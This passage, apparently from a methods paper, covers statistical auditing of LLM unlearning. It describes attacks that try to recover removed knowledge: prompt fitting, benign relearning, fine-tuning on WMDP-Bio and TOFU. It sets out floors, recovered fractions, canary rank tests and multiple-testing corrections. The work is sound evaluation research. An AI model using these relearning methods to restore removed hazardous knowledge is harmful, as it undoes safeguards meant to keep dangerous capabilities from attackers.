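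The amount of information a text could hold is only an upper limit on what it does hold. Łucki and colleagues fitted their text on fewer than ten questions, whose answers together carry less than 20 bits. The fitting never used the answers to the other 1,260 or so questions, so the text can help with those only by making the model use what it still knows, through a pattern they share with the fitted questions, such as a tendency for the longest option to be correct, or through information from the original model. The third is possible because the fitting also favors texts that make the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original model, which knows the answers. An auditor can rule out the third by leaving the original model out of the attack.

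To support their objection, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP-Bio test until it had memorized the answers, then used seven of the questions to fit a text to this model. When they put the text before questions to the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. That is about 177 more correct answers, at most seven of which could come from the questions used to fit the text. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so the text may have helped it use biology it already knew or exploit clues in the options. Fitting a second text to a model that had not memorized the answers would help to separate these explanations. If that text raised accuracy as much, the memorized answers would not have contributed to the gain.

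Other evidence also suggests that test-taking explains the attacks' higher scores. Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy for the prompt attack on an unlearned model when they scored it by letter probabilities, but 26.3% when they scored the answers the model wrote out. O'Brien and colleagues' activation attack on their filtered models worked only in the multiple-choice format.

Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may bring in. This budget would be very loose if it counted every bit the prompt could hold. The relevant quantity is how much the attack's data reveal about the test answers, and Deeb and Roger's test also relies on an assumption about this quantity.

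### Relearning from text without the answers

An attacker can also train the model on harmless text that doesn't contain the answers, which researchers call benign relearning. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues took a model that had lost the titles of books by TOFU's authors and trained it on questions and answers that mentioned only other books. When the unlearning had been light, the model then produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. A model without this knowledge learned none of the titles from the same data, so the recovered titles must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

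A similar comparison used passages from a Harry Potter novel. General facts about the characters helped an unlearned model reproduce the passages, but didn't help a model that had not been made to memorize them.

The evidence on WMDP is less clear because the models had learned the material in their original training. After unlearning by gradient ascent, accuracy was 24.67%. Further training on relevant general text raised it to 47.79%, and the same kind of text in German raised it to 43.76%, but gibberish left it at 25.05%. The gibberish result shows that further training alone was not enough to restore accuracy, but not how much the model learned from the relevant text. Always choosing the longest answer also achieves 46%, only slightly less than the highest of these scores.

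A failed attack of this kind is weak evidence of removal. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", applied unlearning, and then trained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced the pair again in every test after 17 steps if the pair had appeared seven times in each list, but never if it had appeared only once. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that indirect data recover far less than the forgotten examples themselves. It disregards any attack setting in which no unlearned model recovers much, because such a setting cannot distinguish robust from weak unlearning. An auditor should therefore first show that the attack works on a model known to hold the knowledge, such as Deeb and Roger's model with the untouched first half.

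The form of the sentences in the relearning text also matters. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that sorts relearning text by how closely its topic matches the forgotten material. Results on BLUR suggested that text on closer topics recovers more of that material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, repeated the comparison with the same number of training steps for every text, and most of the difference disappeared.

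They then used TOFU to separate the effect of a question's topic from that of its form. The test questions asked for the full names of forgotten authors, given details such as birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. The other contained requests for full names in nearly the same words, but about different authors. Relearning on the second set recovered more names with all three unlearning methods. For example, after unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set restored names within a few relearning steps, while the first set restored none.

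Yoon and colleagues attribute this to phrases that all the answers repeat, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning reduced the probability of these phrases more than that of the names themselves. Training on similar sentences restores the phrases, and the model can then produce the names. When they paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, the attack recovered nothing from models unlearned for 50 steps. An audit should therefore include attack text in the same form as the forgotten material, and passing with one form of text doesn't show that a model would pass with others.

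Their control also shows why measuring a floor is better than reasoning about it. A retrained model that had never learned about these authors produced none of the names after up to 47 steps on either set, even though the questions about the same authors contain the answers. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and its answer is Kuwait City. A person could use that to answer the test question about an author born there.

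### Answers drawn at random

If someone draws the answer to a question at random before training, an auditor can calculate exactly how a model without that knowledge would behave. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) proposes this method for publishers who want to show that a developer used their articles. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article, then compare the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to other nine-digit numbers.

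Suppose there are N possible answers and the model ranks the true one r-th. The p-value is

p = r / N.

After the attack, the model's ranking of the N answers is fixed. If its weights and the attack data carry no information about which answer was drawn, the true answer is equally likely to be in any of the N positions, so the probability that it is among the first r is r/N. This holds for every model that training might have produced, so the auditor doesn't need a never-trained model or an estimate of the variation between seeds.

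This is also the closest available test of Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, because the random draw gives each possible answer a known probability. If the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, and the attacker has no other information about the draw, the rank is uniformly distributed.

Researchers call a random secret planted in training data a canary. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure of how well a model remembers one:

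exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

Since p = r/N, exposure equals −log₂ p. An exposure of 1 corresponds to p = 0.5 and an exposure of 10 to about 0.001. A positive average exposure is not evidence of memory, because the average is above zero even when a model remembers nothing. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, points out that the average rank in that case corresponds to an exposure of about 1. The average of the exposures themselves is higher, about 1.4 with 100 alternatives.

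*Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) plants 20 canaries, such as network addresses, and compares each with 100 variants in the same format. If the true value is a random draw from the 101 candidates, ranking first gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01, and ranking fifth gives just under 0.05.

Twenty canaries together can reveal weaker traces. If the model retains no knowledge of them, each has a 5/101 chance of ranking in the top five, so about one of the 20 should do so. If three rank in the top five, p = 0.074, and if four do, p = 0.015. The auditor can also use the average rank, which has an expected value of 51 if no knowledge remains. An average of 40 gives p ≈ 0.046, even if no single canary ranks near the top. The auditor doesn't need to correct these calculations for related questions as long as each value is drawn independently.

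The test can find knowledge that a model never shows in its answers. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses ranks for this reason, but notes that a model may rank a code first and still not produce it when asked. A significant rank shows that information remains, but a separate test is needed to establish whether an attacker could extract it. Unlearning can also reveal the true value by pushing it toward the bottom of the ranking, so the auditor should test both ends.

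Most real facts don't meet the condition because nobody drew them at random. For example, a model that has learned that the United Nations was founded in 1945 may assign a high probability to 1948 as the World Health Organization's founding year without having learned that date. Collecting comparison facts later doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that texts written after a model's training differ from older ones in other ways, such as the dates they mention. They also give an example in which a model not trained on a certain text would still appear familiar with it half the time by chance, but never with any of the comparison texts. The comparison texts would therefore give an estimated false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate is 50%.

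### The savings method

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people who can no longer recall something they once learned. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much less work it took him to relearn a list than to learn it the first time. In terms of training steps,

savings = (steps to learn new facts − steps to relearn forgotten facts) / steps to learn new facts.

If a model needs 80 steps for new facts and 60 for forgotten ones, the savings are 25%.

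An auditor can write facts in matched pairs, such as the birthdays of two invented people, and toss a coin to decide which fact in each pair goes into the training data. After unlearning, the auditor trains the model on both facts of every pair and records which it learns first. If no trace of the original training remains, each is equally likely to come first. With 100 pairs, the result is significant at the 0.05 level if the unlearned fact comes first in at least 59, and 60 gives p = 0.028. Because the same network learns both facts, general damage to its ability to learn affects them equally, whereas such damage could distort a comparison between two separate models.

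However, the model may learn a forgotten birth year faster only because it has seen the person's name before. In 1971 the psychologist Thomas Nelson dealt with this problem by having people relearn pairs of numbers and words that they had forgotten, some unchanged and some with a new word for the old number. They did better on the unchanged pairs. An auditor can do the same by training one copy of the unlearned model on the true pairs of forgotten names and birth years, and other copies on the same names with the years shuffled. Names and years are equally familiar to every copy, so only knowledge of which year belongs to which name can give the first copy an advantage.

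If the original pairing was random, the p-value again comes from a rank. If the model learns the true pairs faster than it learns each of 19 shuffled versions, then p = 1/20. This takes 20 attacks on one unlearned model, which requires far less compute than training 19 models from scratch. The test should again be two-sided where possible, because unlearning can push a model away from the true answers and make them slower to learn than new ones.

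### Existing facts and planted facts

The table shows what each substitute assumes and whether an auditor can use it for facts that are already in a model.

| Substitute | Main assumption | Facts already in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out facts | Training facts reveal nothing about test facts | Yes |
| Text without the answers | The text doesn't teach the answers | Yes |
| Rank among random alternatives | Someone drew the answer at random | Only if it was random to begin with |
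| Matched new facts | New and forgotten facts are equally easy to learn | Approximately; exact only with random assignment before training |
| Shuffled pairs | The original pairing was random | Only if it was random to begin with |

Some existing facts, such as passwords, account numbers and the last digits of many phone numbers, are close to random. An auditor can use the rank test on these without planting anything, provided that the alternatives follow the same format and the true value cannot be inferred from other data. The test is therefore well suited to requests to delete personal data.

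Dangerous biology is different because its facts are connected and nobody chose them at random. For an existing model, the best option is probably to run Deeb and Roger's test and measure the floor on another model that lacks the material. A developer who expects to need unlearning later can plant random facts in the training data, though the result will still be only indirect evidence about the biology. Deeb and Roger's birthday results suggest that unlearning may also look too robust if the developer teaches the planted facts in a short extra round of training, so the developer should mix them into the original training data, in documents like those the model will later have to forget.

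## Partial recovery and how to express it

An attack usually leaves the unlearned model somewhere between the floor and the original model's score. The recovered fraction gives that position as one number:

F = (s_U − a₀) / (s_O − a₀),

where s_U is the unlearned model's score after the attack, s_O is the original model's score and a₀ is the floor. F is 0 if the attack brings back nothing that the test can detect, and 1 if the model again does as well as the original.

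The 88% that Deeb and Roger report comes from a simpler ratio, s_U / s_O, which leaves out the floor. If the original model scores 64.4%, as Zephyr-7B did in the audit by Łucki and colleagues, a model that only guesses still has a ratio of 25 / 64.4, or 39%. The guessing model's ratio would be 25% if the original scored 100%, and 83% if the original scored 30%.

The flaw matters little when recovery is high. With an original score of 64.4%, a ratio of 88% means a score of 56.7% and a recovered fraction of 80%, so Deeb and Roger's conclusion holds. The flaw matters more when recovery is low. Two of their methods had ratios below 35% on the invented birthdays. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, its unlearned versions scored below about 35% and the recovered fraction was below about 13%, so the unlearning worked better than the ratio suggests.

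Auditors should apply the same attack to the original model, as Deeb and Roger do, because further training can improve its test-taking too. Łucki and colleagues measured the original only without an attack, and their highest score for RMU, 64.7%, gives an F of 101%. Auditors should report values above 100% or below zero unchanged, because resetting them to 100% or zero would bias an average over several runs.

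Other papers use parts of this scale. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) rates unlearning relative to the original model's lead over random guessing. Jang and colleagues rescale scores in some of their charts so that 25% becomes zero. They measured Zephyr-7B at 66.5%, so the 57.3% they recovered from its ELM version gives an F of 78%. Using the 64.4% that Łucki and colleagues measured for the original model, F would be 82%. The auditor should therefore test all the models with the same software and prompts.

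### The floor and the margin of error

The table applies three floors to the scores that Łucki and colleagues obtained by training on five forget-set examples. The 39.9% floor is the score of O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model, and the 46% floor is the score of the longest-answer rule. Neither is a measured floor for Zephyr-7B, so the last two columns only illustrate the effect.

| Unlearned model | Score after attack | F, floor 25% | F, floor 39.9% | F, floor 46% |
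|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 62.4% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Refusal training | 57.3% | 82% | 71% | 61% |
| NPO | 47.4% | 57% | 31% | 8% |

The conclusion about RMU is the same with any of these floors, but as the floor rises, NPO goes from losing most of its protection to losing almost none. Raising the floor by one percentage point lowers F by about (1 − F) / (s_O − a₀) points, so an error in the floor changes F the most when recovery is low and the original model's score is close to the floor. For NPO, raising the floor by one point lowers F by about 1.1 points at a floor of 25% and about 5 points at a floor of 46%.

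A small lead over the floor also magnifies chance errors in F. If the original model scores 30% and the floor is 25%, each percentage point of the unlearned model's accuracy changes F by 20 points. On 157 questions, that model's score has a standard error of nearly four points, which becomes more than 70 points of F. Changing the question format can create the same problem. In O'Brien and colleagues' cloze format, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, so each point of accuracy changes F by about nine points.

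If the errors in the three scores are independent, the standard error of F is approximately

√(v_U + F² v_O + (1 − F)² v₀) / (s_O − a₀),

where v_U, v_O and v₀ are the squared standard errors of the unlearned model's score, the original's score and the floor. For NPO with an exact floor of 25%, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 65% on all 1,273 questions. On 157 questions it would run from 34% to 79%. If the floor is 39.9% and comes from a model that answered the same 1,273 questions, the interval is 17% to 45%, before any allowance for differences between training seeds.

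The errors are correlated, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. To account for this, the auditor resamples the test, drawing questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original, computes all three scores on that sample, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting values of F form the interval. When the original model scores barely above the floor, the denominator is close to zero or negative in some samples, and F can take huge positive or negative values. The interval is then not useful, and the auditor should report the excess recovery in percentage points.

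### Measuring the rise from the unlearned score

Many papers express recovery as the score after the attack minus the score before it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* uses this measure, and some of its models' scores hardly rose under attack because the supposed unlearning had changed almost nothing. The difference is small both for a model that never lost the knowledge and for one that lost it permanently, so the two look equally robust.

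The rise in score also misleads when two methods start from different scores. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, a version of RMU rose from 32.2% to 39.5% on biology, and a version of MLP breaking rose from 22.1% to 29.7%. The rises are nearly equal, at 7.3 and 7.6 points. But the original model scored 64.0%, so with guessing (25%) as the floor, the recovered fractions are 37% and 12%. Almost three of the second model's 7.6 points only brought it up to the guessing level.

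For the paper's matched comparison, the researchers saved MLP-breaking models after every round of unlearning, attacked each one, and picked pairs with nearly the same starting accuracy. In each pair, one model used only the first of the paper's two additions, a filter on the weight updates, and the other used both.

| Questions | Additions | Before attack | After attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
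| Cybersecurity | First only | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Cybersecurity | Both | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |
| Biology | First only | 23.2% | 29.6% | 6.5 |
| Biology | Both | 22.8% | 25.4% | 2.5 |

On cybersecurity, the second addition reduced the rise by 11.3 points in the paper's main, unmatched comparison, but by only 6.6 points with matching. The difference between the scores after the attack was similar either way, at 5.6 points without matching and 6.3 with it. An auditor who compares final scores can therefore avoid attacking every saved model. The test sets are small, though, with about 41 questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology.

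Dividing the rise by the room left for improvement does not solve the problem. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) computes

(p_t − p₀) / (p_original − p₀),

where p_t is the probability of the forgotten answers after t steps of the attack and p₀ is the probability before it. Apply the same formula to accuracy, with an original score of 64.4%. A model that goes from 40% to 50% has recovered 41% of the available room, and one that goes from 25% to 45% has recovered 51%. The second model looks worse, although it ends with less knowledge. Measured from a floor of 25%, their recovered fractions are 63% and 51%.

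A score may also rise because the attack repairs general damage to the model, improving its ability to answer questions of any kind. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, therefore reports the change on a matched set of control questions next to each recovery figure. If the control score also rises by five points, the attack has probably restored more than the forgotten knowledge.

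### Knowing a few facts fully or every fact slightly

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest on four-option questions. Its accuracy is

A = k + 0.25 (1 − k), which gives k = (A − 0.25) / 0.75.

This is the correction for guessing used in school and university exams. An accuracy of 40% gives k = 0.2, or one answer in five. With a floor of 25%, the recovered fraction F is the unlearned model's k divided by the original model's k. If the original model scores 64.4%, its k is 0.525, so an unlearned model that scores 40% has an F of 38%.

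But the formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and an accuracy of 40% also fits other states. The model could have a 40% chance of choosing the correct option on every question. Or it could know none of the answers but be able to rule out some wrong options. Ruling out one option on every question gives an accuracy of 33%, which the formula would convert to knowing 11% of the answers. Ruling out two options on 40% of the questions and one on the rest gives exactly 40%.

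| State of the model | Accuracy | Information per question |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 20% of answers, guesses the rest | 40% | 0.40 bits |
| Chooses the correct option 40% of the time on every question | 40% | at least 0.08 bits |
| Rules out two wrong options on 40% of questions, one on the rest | 40% | 0.65 bits |

The model that cannot identify any answer with certainty holds the most information about the answers. Accuracy is a poor measure of how much information remains, and so is the recovered fraction.

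Methods with similar averages can also differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. *REBEL* (2026) compared NPO with SimNPO, a simplified variant, on the WMDP questions. The two had similar accuracy and relearning curves, but the attack success rate was 60% against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU, where their average scores were again broadly similar, the order reversed, with 36% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO. The averages were therefore a poor way to rank the two methods, though these rates don't show whether concentrated knowledge was the reason.

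### Asking the same question repeatedly

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so an auditor can ask the same question many times and count how often the correct answer appears. If every question has the same probability p of a correct answer, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

For a given average p, this is the highest possible share. When some questions are easier for the model than others, many of its correct answers are to questions it has already got right, so fewer new questions are counted.

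In one 2026 experiment, a model answered correctly in about 5% of single attempts, and it answered about 30% of the questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts. If every question had the same 5% chance per attempt, that second figure would have been 56%, so the knowledge was concentrated on some of the questions. If the model had known 5% of the answers perfectly and the rest not at all, the figure would have stayed at 5%. Both rates would fit a model with about a 16% chance per attempt on roughly a third of the questions and no chance on the rest, but other patterns would fit too. Counting the correct attempts for each question would distinguish between these patterns.

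*Leak@k* makes this kind of measurement on TOFU with 200 responses per question. If c of the n responses to a question reveal the answer, the probability that a random selection of m responses includes at least one of those c is 1 − C(n − c, m) / C(n, m). Averaging this over the questions gives a more precise estimate than generating only m responses. The table shows results for a small Llama model. A second language model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. LoUK is another unlearning method.

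| Model | 1 response | 16 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never-trained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |

LoUK resembles the 2026 experiment. Equal odds would have given 55% after 16 responses, nearly twice the observed share. LoUK's rise from 5% to 60% doesn't indicate a serious leak, because the never-trained model reaches 62%. Some TOFU answers are probably easy to hit by luck in 128 tries, and the judging model may accept some wrong ones. The floor therefore rises with the number of attempts, so the auditor has to compute F with the same number for all three models. NPO's recovered fraction is 31% with one response, 40% with 16 and 47% with 128.

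Counting the questions a model answers correctly at least once is useless when each has four options, because random guessing succeeds within 16 tries 99% of the time. The auditor should look at how often the model is right on each question. With ten attempts per question, a model that knows a fifth of the answers gets all ten right on at least a fifth of the questions, while a model with a 40% chance on every question does so on about one question in 10,000. But a model may also answer consistently when it is guessing. If it always picks the same arbitrary option for a given question, it will be right every time on a quarter of the questions. Sampling a never-trained model in the same way would show how common such consistent guessing is.

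### Judging the whole range of answers

Evaluators usually check only one answer per question, which the model generates by always choosing the most probable next token. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that this misses the risk in practice, because users receive randomly sampled answers. They add that leaking a password or a social security number in a small fraction of answers can be as bad as leaking it widely.

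They propose sampling n answers to a question, counting the leaks, and computing an upper confidence limit on the probability that the next answer leaks. If none of the n answers leaks, the 95% limit is about 3/n, or 0.3% with 1,024 samples. For graded scores, such as overlap with the true answer, they use a more general limit on the probability of exceeding a chosen score. This limit is much looser, and with 1,024 samples it cannot fall below 3.8%, even if no sample exceeds the chosen score.

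Scholten and colleagues tried this on a Llama-2 model that other researchers had made to forget the Harry Potter books. The model's most probable answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but for 38% of the questions, the upper limit on leakage was above 10%. Having few samples can make the limit high even when nothing leaks. But if every question had the same number of samples, a question with no leaks would have the lowest limit, which must be 10% or less because the limits for the other 62% were. In that case, the model must have produced the key word at least once for each of the 38%. The calculation doesn't account for how many of those words a model that had never read the books would produce. Each limit also applies to only one wording of the question, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge.

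Answer probabilities can replace much of this sampling. The probability a model assigns to an exact answer is the long-run share of samples that would match it exactly. If that probability is one in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, but can compute the probability in a single pass. But the computed probability covers only one wording, while a sample can reveal the same fact in other words.

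On multiple-choice questions, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses the average probability of the correct option as its accuracy score. This score registers small changes that don't alter the model's top choice, and it varies less by chance than counting right and wrong answers. But it also depends on how confident the model is. If a model gives the correct option 30% on every question and each of the three wrong ones 23.3%, its average is only five points above guessing, yet an attacker who always takes the most probable option gets every answer right. An unlearning method could lower this score by making the model less confident without changing its top choice, so auditors should report ordinary accuracy as well.

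### When one recovered fact is a failure

Whether an average is enough depends on who would be harmed. If an attack recovers one phone number out of 1,000, the recovered fraction is only 0.1%, which would pass under almost any tolerance even though someone's private number was exposed. For private records, the criterion should therefore apply to each record separately, so that the audit fails if, for any record, the probability of revealing it exceeds a small limit ε.

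A single hit is also strong evidence in this case. If the last seven digits of a phone number are random, a guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. Even with sixteen guesses at each of 1,000 numbers, the chance of any accidental hit is below 0.2%. One correct answer to a four-option question is very weak evidence, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

Mandal and Gottwald use two thresholds in their definition of suppression for models that generate images or other data:

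P(sim(x, forget set) ≥ δ) ≤ ε.

Here x is a generated sample, sim is a measure of similarity, δ is how similar a sample must be to count as a reproduction, and ε is the limit on how often reproductions can occur. For a phone number, δ would be set so that only a match on every digit counts. A publisher might set it lower, to catch near copies of a passage. But the probability is taken over everything the model generates, so a model that reproduces one person's photograph once in 10,000 images would pass with ε = 0.001. To protect individuals, the auditor would have to apply the definition to each record separately, using prompts that ask for that record.

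Checking every record takes more work, and there seems to be no good way to predict which ones need checking. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 398 unlearned TOFU models by looking for forgotten names among the words that the models' middle layers favoured. They scaled the result like a recovered fraction, with the never-trained model at 0 and the original at 1, and the median was 0.69 before any attack. When they attacked a selection of the models, those with higher values tended to recover in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). But the measure did not help predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that did not, their planned test identified the one that returned 50.4% of the time, and the best alternative did so 58% of the time.

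Song and colleagues count a fact as revived if the attack raises the answer's overlap with the true answer from below half of the original model's overlap to at least half. They then subtract the revival rate of a never-trained model after the same attack. The cut-off gives a result for each fact, but it is arbitrary. A rise from 49% to 51% of the original model's overlap counts as revival, but a rise from zero to 49% does not. Recovering half an answer may also be harmless in a biography but damaging in a medical record.

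For a hazardous skill, one recovered fact usually matters little, because an attacker needs many pieces that work together. An aggregate criterion such as the tolerance null is therefore reasonable, although it also matters how the recovered knowledge is distributed. Suppose the model knows half of all the steps across many dangerous procedures, each with ten steps. If it knows every step of half the procedures, an attacker can carry out that half. If the steps it knows are a random half, it has all ten for only about one procedure in a thousand. The average is 50% in both cases. A single fact can also be decisive if it is the one step that an attacker could not find in a textbook. An expert would have to identify such facts before the audit and test them separately.

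The number of attempts to allow depends on whether the attacker can quickly recognize a correct answer. Someone with 16 candidate passwords can try them all in a minute, so the right measure is whether any of the 16 attempts succeeds. But each of 16 versions of a laboratory procedure might take weeks to test, so how often the model gives the correct version matters more than whether it ever does.

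## Correcting for many attacks, settings and metrics

Auditors rarely stop at one attack. Łucki and colleagues tried several on each of three models, and most attacks have settings to choose, such as the learning rate. Each attempt gives a model without the knowledge another chance at a lucky score. If an auditor runs k independent tests on such a model, each at the 0.05 level, the probability of at least one false positive is

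1 − 0.95^k.

The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one test falsely shows recovery. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false positive rate, it is 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100. Attacks on one model are related, because they share its weights and usually the test questions. If 20 attacks all produced the same answers, the family-wise rate would stay at 5%. For k tests, it cannot exceed k times 5%, however the tests are related.

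### Methods of correction

The Bonferroni correction relies on that upper limit. With k attacks, a test counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/k, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the attacks are related. The table shows how many four-option questions a model must then get right for the auditor to reject the hypothesis that it is guessing.

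| Attacks | False-positive rate without correction, if independent | Correct answers needed out of 157 | Correct answers needed out of 1,273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 49 (31.2%) | 345 (27.1%) |
| 20 | 64% | 56 (35.7%) | 363 (28.5%) |
| 100 | 99.4% | 59 (37.6%) | 371 (29.1%) |

The correction matters much less on a long test. Correcting for even a million attacks would raise the threshold on WMDP-Bio only to about 32%, so the number of attacks tried could not explain the 62.4% accuracy that Łucki and colleagues got from RMU.

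Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and gives the same guarantee. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Suppose five attacks have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03 and 0.4. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only the first attack is significant. Under Holm's method the second is also significant, because 0.012 is below 0.05/4 (0.0125), but the third is not, because 0.018 is above 0.05/3 (about 0.0167). Holm's method helps only when the auditor wants to name the attacks that worked. For the claim that at least one attack recovered the knowledge, the two methods always agree, because both require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/k.

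False discovery rate control is a looser standard that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/k, and counts the i smallest p-values as significant. In the example, it accepts four of the five attacks. If the model has no knowledge, every significant result is false, so the procedure also limits the risk of wrongly claiming that some attack worked, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way. But it doesn't give that protection to each attack on the list. It suits an auditor who wants to find which of 1,000 forgotten facts may have returned and will check those facts again afterward.

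A permutation test of the maximum suits overlapping attacks better. The auditor keeps the answers that the model gave under every attack, draws a random answer key, scores all the attacks against it and records the highest score. Ten thousand random keys show how high the best score gets by luck. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random keys whose best score reaches the real one) / 10,001.

If 100 attacks all give the same answers, the threshold on 157 questions stays at 49 correct, whereas a Bonferroni correction would raise it to 59. The test assumes that each option is equally likely to be correct, so its chance baseline is 25%. It can't account for clues such as answer length. If an attack used the test answers during training, the auditor would also have to repeat the training with each random key.

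Ribero and colleagues use a related method to combine several measures of distance between distributions. On simulated data, no single measure was best at detecting every kind of difference. Their combined test, f-Agg, performed nearly as well as the best test on a benchmark that favored the MMD. An auditor who doesn't know in advance which measure will be sensitive could use such a test instead of picking the most favorable result.

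### The best of 36 scores

Selection also happens within a single attack. Deeb and Roger trained at six learning rates for six epochs (passes through the training facts) and tested the model after every epoch. For each learning rate, they took the highest of the six scores and averaged it over two choices of test group. They then reported the accuracy for the best learning rate, so the reported figure was selected from 36 combinations of learning rate and epoch.

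They define their target as the highest expected accuracy that any attack can reach. If the model is guessing, every attack has an expected accuracy of 25%, so the target is also 25%. The best observed score will usually be higher, since the expected value of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expected values.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate how much higher. They compare the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(x) is the probability that one guesser gets at most x of n questions right, then

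P(best ≤ x) = F(x)^t,

expected best = Σ [1 − F(x − 1)^t], summed over x from 1 to n.

If 36 people independently guess the answers to the same 157 four-option questions, the highest score among them will on average be 51.0 correct answers, or 32.5%. That is higher than the 31.2% Deeb and Roger got from their control, the model that had never learned the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger average over two test groups, which reduces chance variation and lowers the expected figure to about 31.5%. The scores are also correlated, because a model changes only gradually from one epoch to the next, and this lowers the figure further. If every pair of scores on the same questions has correlation ρ, the expected gain over 25% shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The table uses a bell-curve approximation where ρ is above zero. Its last column assumes that the control went through the full procedure, but Deeb and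 Roger don't say whether it did.

| Correlation between scores | Expected best of 36 | Expected result of the full procedure | Chance that the full procedure gives 31.2% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | 31.5% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 30.3% | 29.6% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 28.4% | 27.9% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 27.4% | 27.1% | 4% |

If the scores from different epochs are moderately correlated, guessing and selection would produce the control's 31.2%. If they are very highly correlated, that score would be a little surprising, and training on the other birthdays may have raised it by a few points. The scores for each epoch would settle this by showing the correlation.

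In either case, 31.2% is a better floor than 25% for other results selected in the same way, although one control gives only a rough estimate. For the two unlearning methods that did well on the birthdays, the recovered fraction is up to about 13% with a floor of 25% but less than 6% with a floor of 31.2%, if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. The 88% recovery of knowledge from original training is too large for selection to explain. Deeb and Roger's margin of error, at most 5.5 percentage points, covers only chance variation in an average over two test groups and doesn't include the upward bias from choosing the best score.

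### Choosing the attack and scoring it separately

The cleanest remedy is to choose the settings on one set of questions and score the attack once on another. The final score then comes from a single attempt, so the ordinary threshold of 49 out of 157 applies. With Deeb and Roger's five groups of facts, an auditor could train on three groups, use the fourth to choose the learning rate and epoch, and test on the fifth. Training on 471 facts instead of 628 might weaken the attack slightly, but the test would keep all 157 questions.

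An auditor with a never-trained model can instead give both models the same number of tries and compare their best scores. The bias from selecting the best score cancels only if scores vary equally across tries for both models. If the unlearned model's score varies widely with the learning rate while the never-trained model's barely changes, selection still raises the unlearned model's best score more.

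An auditor without a never-trained model or spare questions can use Yauney and Mimno's baseline, which is the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were attempts. They tested six language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 16 tasks, using up to 200 sets of worked examples per task. The best set beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the stronger baseline. The stronger baseline was also a better predictor of whether the best prompt would beat chance on held-out questions, where these were available.

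The effect is much smaller on longer tests. On 100 two-option questions, the best score among ten guessers averages 57.5%. On 1,000 questions, reaching that average takes more than 10,000 guessers.

Guessing models often exceed the expected best score, so it should not be used as a significance threshold. With 157 questions and 36 independent attempts, the average best score from guessing is 51, but 27% of guessing models would score 53 or higher. The p-value for a best score of x is 1 − F(x − 1)^t, which falls below 0.05 only at 57 or more correct answers (36.3%). If the attempts are positively correlated, this threshold is too strict and makes a real leak harder to detect. The permutation test avoids this problem by using the correlation in the actual answers.

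### When every attack has to stay below the tolerance

All these corrections are for claiming that at least one attack recovered the knowledge. An auditor doesn't need them to claim that every attack stayed below the tolerance.

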